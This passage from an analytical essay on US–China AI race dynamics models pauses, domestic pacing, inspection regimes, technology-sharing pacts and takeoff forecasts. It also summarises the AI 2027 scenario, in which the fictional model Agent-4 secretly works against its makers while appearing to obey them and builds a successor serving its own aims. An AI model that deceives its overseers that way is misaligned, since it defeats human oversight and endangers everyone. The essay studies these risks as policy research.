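The claim that these rules raise the risk depends on the first column, where the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both countries. Gan suggests that it might do this through some defensive intervention, but that the danger ends is an assumption of the model. Under this assumption, a rule that delays the leader near the end also delays everyone's safety.

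If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower has finished its own takeoff, a full-speed race is 99 percent likely to end in catastrophe. The likelihood is still 99 percent with the ceiling, and falls to 97 percent with the delay rule and 94 percent with the year-long pause. The ceiling and the delay rule no longer do harm, but none of the three helps much.

When the first arrival does not end the danger, the stricter compute floor is better than the looser one, at 67 percent against 86, whereas it was worse when the first arrival did end the danger. A slower leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower reaches dangerous capability later and knows more about safety by then. How far a leader should slow down therefore depends on whether the first country to finish could safely stop the other's project, and the leader would have to decide long before it could find out.

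Sharing safety research would reduce this dependence. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance of catastrophe after a year's pause would be 47 percent in the last column instead of 94 percent. In a full-speed race, the same sharing would lower the chance only from 99 to 94 percent, because the leader would have less to share and the follower would have less time to use it.

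Gan tested only particular settings of each rule, and a looser ceiling or a shorter delay might do less damage. The follower also never changes its plans in response to the leader, although supporters of domestic pacing hope that it will.

### The case for pacing alone

The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement but thinks the United States should pace its own labs even without one. One reason is that followers progress partly through advances that spread from the leader. In the worked example, the follower is moving at less than half its earlier speed six months after the leader stops.

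China might choose to pause too, because it also has reasons to want AI development to be safe. If it doesn't, American regulators will at least have gained experience that they could use in a later agreement. And if China gets close to taking the lead, the United States can speed up again. Gan's model supports this last point only if the leader notices how close the follower is, restarts before the gap closes, and then moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

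Security is so weak that China might steal superhuman AI almost as soon as American companies built it. If the companies slowed down and spent the time on security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. This would work only if security improved faster than China caught up.

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing could add a year or so at most, while an international agreement could add years or even decades. People who support pacing disagree about whether a year is enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead allows.

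Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. By Gan's numbers, when the first arrival ends the danger, resuming at the slowest pace that still wins is considerably more dangerous than resuming at a moderate one. Slowing China would help, which is presumably why Lifland includes it.

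### The fear of losing the lead

Opponents of a pause think the US lead is too valuable to give up. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites two senior American politicians who hold this view. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead was important.

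Amodei once accepted much of this argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He suggested using export controls to build a lead, then using part of it for safety. With a two-year lead, for instance, the United States might use six months for safety. Doing so would leave little or nothing of the four-to-eight-month lead that the AI Futures Project now estimates, unless China slowed down when it had less to copy.

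Anthropic has also argued that democracies have a large advantage in computing power and that their main task is "to avoid squandering our advantage". This is an argument for tight export controls but not necessarily against pacing, since a country with more chips can pause for longer and restart faster. A pause would still use up some of the advantage the controls are supposed to protect.

A better objection is that if the leader uses up a month of its lead now, it won't have that month later, when AI is more dangerous and a pause might do more good. An early pause that achieved little could leave the two countries closer together just as they entered the riskiest part of takeoff, when neither could risk being cautious. How strong this objection is depends on how long takeoff lasts. In Gan's model, if takeoff lasts 18 months, the leader does best to pause at the very beginning. If it lasts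 36 months, the best time to begin is almost 15 months in, and the pause leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project recognises that early pacing may leave less slack, but warns that by the time everyone agrees on the right moment, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones or the government may have changed its mind. Early practice would also make later pacing more competent. I would put more weight on this than on the exact starting month in a model, because the length of takeoff is so uncertain.

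Some of the fear also rests on an unclear idea of what a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in and how large it has to be. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Bauschard doubts that better models alone would bring military dominance. The leader loses less by pausing if a small lead is worth little. Bauschard also points out that Katzke and Futerman's warning about losing control applies if a small lead could grow into overwhelming power.

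The Chinese experts Qi quotes think that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. A pause paired with tighter export controls may strengthen that belief. The controls would give the United States more time, but they could also make China less likely to see the pause as an invitation to stop.

### Pausing from behind

Perhaps the follower should pause first. A follower with no chance of winning will lose whether or not it races, so it might as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful. Once the follower has stopped, the leader can slow down without losing the race. In Gan's model, a leader that would otherwise have to keep moving could then choose the 6 percent risk.

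The follower's side of the argument has four conditions:

- It can't catch up while both sides continue at their current speeds.
- The leader won't slow down so much by itself that the follower could overtake.
- The follower would rather survive under a victorious leader than see AI take over.
- The first to reach some level of AI controls the outcome, so there is no useful second prize.

If all four hold exactly, the follower has given up nothing, and any chance that the leader responds by slowing down is an improvement. The follower therefore doesn't need to trust the leader.

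In practice, the follower will usually have some chance of winning. Suppose it values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −2, and the race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If the follower stops, there is an even chance that the leader slows down enough to reduce the risk to 30 percent, so the expected risk falls to 35 percent. That reduction is worth 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, to the follower. But stopping also gives up the chance of victory. Since the race has a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, that chance is worth 0.6 times the follower's probability of winning if no catastrophe occurs. The follower should stop if that probability is below about 17 percent.

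The leader can wait for as long as the extra safety seems worth the delay, provided it can see that the follower has stopped, detect any restart, and resume in time to stay ahead. Waiting also depends on no new method appearing during the pause that would let the follower overtake the leader.

In the earlier game, a follower that was well behind kept racing while the leader paused, because each side chose only once and the follower could exploit the leader's caution. In this game, the leader watches the follower and restarts if the follower does, which removes most of what the follower would gain by racing.

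The follower also has reason to stop because its own AI adds to the danger. If the follower gives up for good and the leader continues at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 80 to 75 percent. If the danger would otherwise have lasted until both finished, the chance falls from 99 to 75 percent.

China fits these conditions poorly today. It is months behind rather than years, it can copy much of what American labs produce, and a lucky discovery could put it ahead. Its leaders may also doubt that a victorious United States would treat them well. The argument suits a lab or country that clearly cannot win, but a pause by such a competitor would reassure the leader less. If there are several followers, all of those close enough to threaten the lead would have to pause.

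A leader could also make the conditions true by racing so hard that its rivals lose hope of winning, but if they carried on anyway, the result would be a faster race. Promising to share the benefits of victory would be a safer way to persuade them to stop, if they believed the promise.

Finally, the argument assumes fairly smooth progress. If capability can jump suddenly, a follower can't be sure it has lost, and a leader that pauses may not have time to restart. If making advanced AI safe takes many years, a lead of a few months won't be enough, no matter which developer pauses first.

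## How long a joint pause can hold

A leader that pauses alone has to restart before its rival catches up. If both sides stop, neither gains on the other, and the pause can last as long as the agreement does. In Gan's model, a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of a global catastrophe. A 12-month pause lowers that to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone and 27 percent if both sides pause, so the follower's cooperation makes little difference in the first year. But cooperation allows a longer pause, which lowers the risk further, to 7 percent at 24 months and 2.3 percent at 36 months.

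These figures again assume that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. This assumption matters far more than the length of the pause, since extending the pause from 12 to 24 months lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points.

Whether the leader's arrival ends the danger matters so much because the two countries learn about safety at very different rates. In two years, a paused leader that moves its capability research into safety cuts its later hazards to about 1 percent of their original level, while the follower cuts its own only to about 36 percent. If the leader's arrival ends the danger, the follower never reaches the worst part of its takeoff. Otherwise, the follower goes through its entire takeoff with much less safety knowledge than the leader.

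### Making cheating unprofitable

Each side will be tempted to break out, that is, to advance in secret while the other keeps its word. Gan models this as a game played at one review date. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one advances unopposed and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then

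both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

break out unopposed: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

wait while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose now that inspectors would discover a breakout at a rate of *m* findings a month, and that a finding is useful only within a response window of *w* months. The probability of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater also ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2, so cheating doesn't pay if

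3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w.

Inspections also cost money. In the example, each country pays 27*m*, and it gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0). It will therefore refuse any agreement in which *m* is above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Inspections can be both strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough to accept only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

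At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so the response window is 12 months and the agreement passes the test. The required detection rate is only 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is rational. Gan's example shows that a fairly low chance of detection can meet that standard.

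A 32 percent detection rate may be too low for a government that can't tolerate a single successful breakout, because a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To lower that chance to 10 percent, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for.

Inspections also don't remove the bad equilibrium in which both countries race. They only turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. If the rival is already racing, a country that pauses at the start gets about 0.73 on average before paying for inspections, while a country that races gets 1.0.

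### Why the window shrinks

If both sides comply fully, the gap in capability stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. At the growth rate Gan assumes, the follower's own research doubles in speed every year, so a follower that breaks out late in the pause catches up faster than one that breaks out at the start. The time it needs to catch up shrinks by less than half each year, because the follower also advances by copying, which extra chips don't speed up in the model.

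| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that no level of monitoring is both sufficient and acceptable. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than accept enough inspections. By comparison, the pause in the *AI 2040* scenario lasts five years.

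The size of the leader's advantage is therefore a poor guide to how safe an agreement is. A government could see the same six-month lead at every review and still, after two years, have less than half as long to respond to cheating as it had at the start. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. The response time would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing.

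### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time, for a planned pause of 36 months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both can cooperate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Inspections cost half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Inspections cost twice as much** | never starts |
| **Restarting takes one month** | 14.8 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from copying, not 81%** | 2.5 |
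| **Follower has as much computing power as the leader** | never starts |
| **Both do the same safety research** | 25.5 |

If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts almost the full term. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the planned end of the pause, so this kind of breakout is no longer possible.

Agreements between near equals are the hardest to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the inspection cost would let an agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the rivals are equal in capability too, any secret progress puts the cheater in front, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a breakout needs a 12-month lead to be decisive,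 but it can't begin if six months is enough.

The leader might also cheat. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's computing power also grows. If the leader's breakout instead becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement again ends at month 12.4. If both sides expect the leader to get 55 percent of strategic control instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8. A leader could therefore prolong the agreement by giving the follower a larger share of control.

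If the follower does as much safety research as the leader during a 36-month pause, the simulated risk falls by about a third, with no change in how quickly anyone can catch up. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive and inspections more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of inspections.

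### How far to trust the date

Gan chose the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The date when the agreement fails is sensitive to these values. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the countries would need a window of 8.6 months, and the agreement would fail after about a year. If control were worth 2, a country would gain nothing by breaking out, and the agreement would need no inspections.

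The risks in the game are also much milder than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would get −0.2 by restarting and at least 0 by waiting. It would wait, and a rival that knew this would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart eventually becomes believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

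If the risk of catastrophe from one country's full-speed takeoff is lower, at 25 percent, the threat to retaliate is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the countries will pay for fewer inspections. At the baseline inspection cost, the agreement fails almost immediately. Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore help a pause by making cooperation more valuable, or undermine it by making retaliation too dangerous.

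It is also uncertain whether the follower's breakout would be decisive. A leader that waits out the whole 36 months still reaches TED-AI first, so the response window matters only if the follower could use its temporary lead. Still, under every change Gan tries, the window, when there is one, is shorter after two years than at the start.

### What inspectors would check

In the game, monitoring is a single quantity that countries can buy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what monitoring might involve. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that could halt progress for decades.

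The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

To enforce these limits, governments must move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so small clusters are of little use for cheating.

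Medium-sized clusters are a bigger problem. At the same rate, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the banned level in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A single run of that size might not be dangerous, but a state able to hide one could also hide several.

At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the reported work to check the reports. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could let a data centre serve customers but not train new models.

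This part of the draft is out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was enough to monitor training, because existing models weren't obviously capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. AI has since sped up its own development considerably, so inspectors would now also have to check what the models in use are working on. Scher and colleagues expected that to be much harder.

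Limits on chips aren't enough by themselves, because better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. A fixed limit on training would therefore allow more capable models over time, so the draft also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes monitoring researchers more feasible than it sounds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the draft and lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. But a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

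To counter the shrinking window, the treaty's executive council could cap the number of AI chips produced each year, so that countries didn't accumulate the means for a quick breakout. Inspectors would have few factories to watch, because most advanced chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The draft also restricts research into better chips, which would add computing power even if the number of chips stayed the same. Scrapping both the existing chips and the industry that makes them would lengthen the window much further, perhaps to a decade or more, but would also end the chips' useful work.

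A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. However, the council decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies when it most needed inspectors.

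The draft also allows harsher responses than restarting a race, from sanctions to, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. If a cheater caught in time got 0 instead of 1.0 in Gan's game, a window of 4.4 months would be enough, and the agreement could last until about month 31. But the cheater has to believe the threat, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres might harm the attacker more than the cheating did.

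### When inspections create a danger

Gan counts only the resources that inspections use. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat those resources as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They think agreements fail because inspections reveal too much.

In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. Inspections have to reveal enough that cheating would probably come to light, but not so much that the monitoring state learns how to attack the other or build up against it. A deal needs a level of openness that meets both conditions, and sometimes there isn't one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

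Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to limit its forces without them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

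Like the warships, a very large data centre is hard to conceal. But satellite pictures can't show whether its chips are training a new model, so AI also resembles the hidden weapons. Many data centres belong to private companies and hold few military secrets, which should make inspections easier to accept, but others serve armies and intelligence agencies. The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, which would give a government planning a breakout good reason to carry it out there.

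Moving chips into declared facilities creates another risk, because the register of facilities also serves as a list of targets. This would worry a government that fears a surprise attack, although Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that other countries could watch the facilities closely and disable them if necessary. The leader has a further reason to be wary, because inspectors who read its training code could take home ideas that help the follower catch up.

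Better verification technology might reveal less confidential information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, so that neither country has to trust processors made by the other. This would provide evidence of how a declared cluster is used, but it wouldn't help find an undeclared one.

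In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement. Rivals that previously expected deception may then take a calculated risk on one with intensive inspections.

### Sharing discoveries instead

Stafford and Trager consider a pact that relies less on inspections. The follower stops pursuing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give its owner a lasting advantage. The leader carries on, and each time it makes a discovery it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes its research, the race begins again. Only the follower pauses, but the danger to both is reduced, because only the leader is trying out new technology and the follower receives technology that has already been tested.

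If the leader persuades the follower to stop by paying cash instead of sharing technology, the gap keeps growing until the follower is too far behind to threaten a race. The leader can then stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before the payments end, and a leader that expects this may never begin to pay. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the follower remains a credible competitor.

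In one version of the model, the pact can work even though the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. The follower may still comply if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or severe, because secret research is then not worthwhile. Compliance is less likely if forecasts that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 are right.

In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises to share one discovery at regular intervals. This pact can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has made no progress may have nothing to share, and the follower can't tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager don't show that the pact would work if neither side could monitor the other.

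One historical model for a joint pause is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the late 1960s, many countries refused to forgo nuclear weapons permanently while five others kept them. The United States and the Soviet Union won them over partly by guaranteeing access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek a bomb. The treaty also requires inspections of the countries that agreed to forgo weapons, so it is weak evidence that sharing technology can replace verification.

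Whether sharing can work often depends on how far the follower is behind the leader. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two discoveries behind, both sides keep the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. A larger penalty for losing the race can help, since a leader with more to lose will share even when its rival is further behind. When the penalty falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the leader won't share no matter how far behind the follower is.

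In Gan's agreement, a follower that can catch up quickly is a problem because it leaves too little time to respond to cheating. In the sharing pact, the follower's ability to catch up helps, because it gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. If ordinary AI is valuable enough, a follower that falls too far behind loses the leader's help and races anyway, even with little hope of winning.

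## What simulations, written scenarios and wargames show

Inspection games and sharing pacts show what two rivals would choose, given a set of payoffs. Researchers also use takeoff simulations, written scenarios and wargames to model how the race develops over time. These methods differ in who decides whether there is a pause. In a takeoff simulation, the user imposes the pause and the model calculates its effect. In a written scenario, the authors decide whether a pause happens. In a wargame, the players decide, and their choice can surprise the designers.

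### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model begins with coding. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project extends the trend in time horizons and guesses how long a horizon the Automated Coder would have. It then adjusts the trend because chips, investment and staff may grow more slowly than they have, which would slow progress, and because AI that helps with AI research would speed it up.

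Once AI does all the coding, experiments become the bottleneck, because a lab has only so many chips to run them on. Progress depends on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which helps the lab build AI with even better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find.

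Takeoff accelerates if AI's research productivity grows faster than the research effort needed for each doubling of capability. Suppose each doubling needs twice as much effort as the one before, but also makes AI three times as productive at research. Each doubling then takes two thirds as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 8 and 5.3, and even an endless series of doublings would fit into 36 months. If AI became only 1.5 times as productive each time, every doubling would take a third longer than the one before.

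The numbers in this example are invented, but the same competing effects determine the outcome in the full model. In some runs, superintelligence arrives within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, takeoff stalls until the lab gets more chips. The project therefore runs the model many times with different parameter values and reports the spread of results.

In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with an 80 percent range from mid-2027 to 2085. Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues thought AI would probably automate all AI research, a harder milestone, in 2027. The model's dates therefore deserve little trust. Its comparisons between policies may be more reliable, because some errors affect both policies being compared.

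The model hardly accounts for competition. Bodkin (2026) notes in *AI Takeoff* that it uses a fixed projection for the growth of computing power, which doesn't respond to progress. In the model, a rival's breakthrough wouldn't make a lab buy more chips, and a pause wouldn't make investors withdraw. The model's online policy explorer lets a user impose a pacing rule and see how the milestones move. Lifland's published example includes a Chinese lab as well as a leading American one.

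### What a waiting period buys

In early December 2026, two groups used the project's modelling to test Amodei's waiting period for new models. Lifland estimated the delay to full automation of AI research and to TED-AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence. The model defines superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, which is well beyond TED-AI.

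| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60 to 90 days** | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| **14 days** | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The estimates are consistent with each other, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same family of models. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

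Why does a 60-day wait cost about two months at one milestone and four at another? Gould and Bostock explain that research doesn't stop during the wait. The lab carries on with its best approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose the lab works at speed *s*₁ with the old model and could work at speed *s*₂ with the new one. A wait of *L* days then costs it

L × (1 − s₁/s₂) days.

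A single wait always delays research by less than the length of the wait. For example, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days if the new model makes research 25 percent faster, and by 30 days if it doubles the speed of research.

The losses add up because each new model has to wait. If AI improves in many small steps, the total delay is roughly

L × ln R,

where *R* is the factor by which research speeds up over the whole period. If research becomes 2.7 times as fast, the delay is about as long as the wait. If it becomes eight times as fast, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about 125 days. This is why the delay is longer for later milestones. Early in takeoff, people do much of the research and a slightly older model is a small handicap. Later, AI does all of it and each new model makes a large difference.

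The formula is an approximation that overstates the effect of long waits when AI is improving very quickly. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait causes 2.6 days of delay per day waited, while a 60-day wait causes 2.1.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate, even assuming that six more generations of models remain once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

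A single postponement does much less. In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gains two to three days. The first formula above would give that result if the late model made research about 5 to 8 percent faster than the model it replaced. Lifland considers a 14-day wait more useful if Anthropic maintains it throughout takeoff.

For these estimates, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal to cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". If labs could use minor upgrades immediately, the model they used during a wait would be closer to the new one and the delay would be shorter.

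The rule also has to specify whether it blocks only the use of the current version or the training of the next one as well. Blocking both would be closer to a pause, but Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, rejects it because developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Wang also argues that better algorithms would accumulate while training was stopped and could then produce a larger jump when it resumed.

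### Small delays and large uncertainties

Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals won't. But the delays are long compared with the time that remains. According to Bodkin, the AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI is July 2027. If a delay of 3.5 to 5 months began in January 2027, it would extend the remaining six months by more than half.

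Limiting computing power would gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay the explosive part of takeoff by about a year. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to this research before the cap. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, cutting that share to 15 percent roughly halves research speed. The slowdown begins at once, while a waiting period has little effect until AI is doing a large share of the research.

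Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the cap for this reason, but would combine it with a wait, which works better in the long run. Larsen and Dean think even the extra year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to establish a more durable policy. None of these delay estimates measures safety directly, and Gan's results show that a delay can raise total risk when a foreign rival is racing.

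Assumptions about research taste affect the forecast more than any of these waiting periods. Bodkin splits research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold at full scale, which a lab can check fairly easily. The other is judging whether a better score reflects a real improvement, which is much harder to check and so harder to train. Bodkin's model predicts TED-AI in June 2027 if AI improves at the second skill as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast.

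That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait. The wait would still cause some delay in either case, but nobody could tell from the arrival date alone whether the wait had worked.

### One decision, two endings

A written scenario can include the politics that a takeoff simulation leaves out. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on trends, wargames and experience at OpenAI. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

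In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is racing against China's leading lab, DeepCent, and against American rivals three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because this helps it in both races. Each new model is more capable and harder to supervise. The fourth, Agent-4, works against its makers while appearing to obey them.

The story splits when evidence of this emerges. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that DeepCent is only a couple of months behind. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own aims, and humanity eventually dies out.

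In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and outside researchers help OpenBrain build a model whose reasoning people can follow. The US government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, which helps it stay ahead of China despite the lost time. Humanity survives, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

In both endings, the committee sees the same evidence and faces the same rival, and only its decision differs. This makes the comparison clear, but the story can't show whether a closer race would have made the committee less likely to slow down, because the race is equally close in both.

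Kokotajlo and colleagues say they had no particular ending in mind when they wrote the first one, the race. They added the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The race is therefore closer to a forecast, while the slowdown was written to reach a chosen outcome. The website offers both endings, but that doesn't mean they are equally likely.

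Some of the scenario's dates now look late. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on METR's findings at Anthropic, that AI was speeding up research in November 2026 by about as much as it does in the story in March 2027. Jurkovic expects superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to make its AI safe during takeoff, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months. But a matching speed-up doesn't show whether politicians and executives will behave as they do in the story.

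Other scenario writers begin with a range of possibilities. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations, listed the main uncertainties about advanced AI and combined different answers into five scenarios, including a plateau in capabilities, a concentration of corporate power, competition between states and a rapid takeoff. Readers of a set like this are less likely to think that racing and slowing down are the only possibilities, though it doesn't give probabilities either.

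### A plan written as a story

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommendation to governments. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. The United States and China delay it through a deal made in 2029, and the last part of the delay is a pause from 2035 to 2040. The scenario assumes the pause and describes what governments would need to do to maintain it.

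Under Plan A, developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Governments also gain the ability to destroy each other's computing power. Publishing the research removes the advantage of stealing it and spreads power more widely, but it also eliminates the frontier developers' lead. Plan A therefore deliberately makes competitors nearly equal, the condition under which agreements are hardest to keep in Gan's model. It relies on openness and the threat of retaliation to restrain them.

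Plan A's dates became outdated within a few months. The AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI now falls roughly two years before the scenario's deal. Soon after publishing the scenario, the project wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement, the reverse of the scenario's order.

The website also sketches alternatives. Plan S is the approach in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and Plan B is the fallback that Lifland recommends if China won't make a deal. In a discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

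Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, argues that nobody has publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much detail as Plan A. Writing out a plan step by step can expose contradictions that are hard to see in a general proposal. Larsen hopes to see competing scenarios for other plans.

### Objections to Plan A

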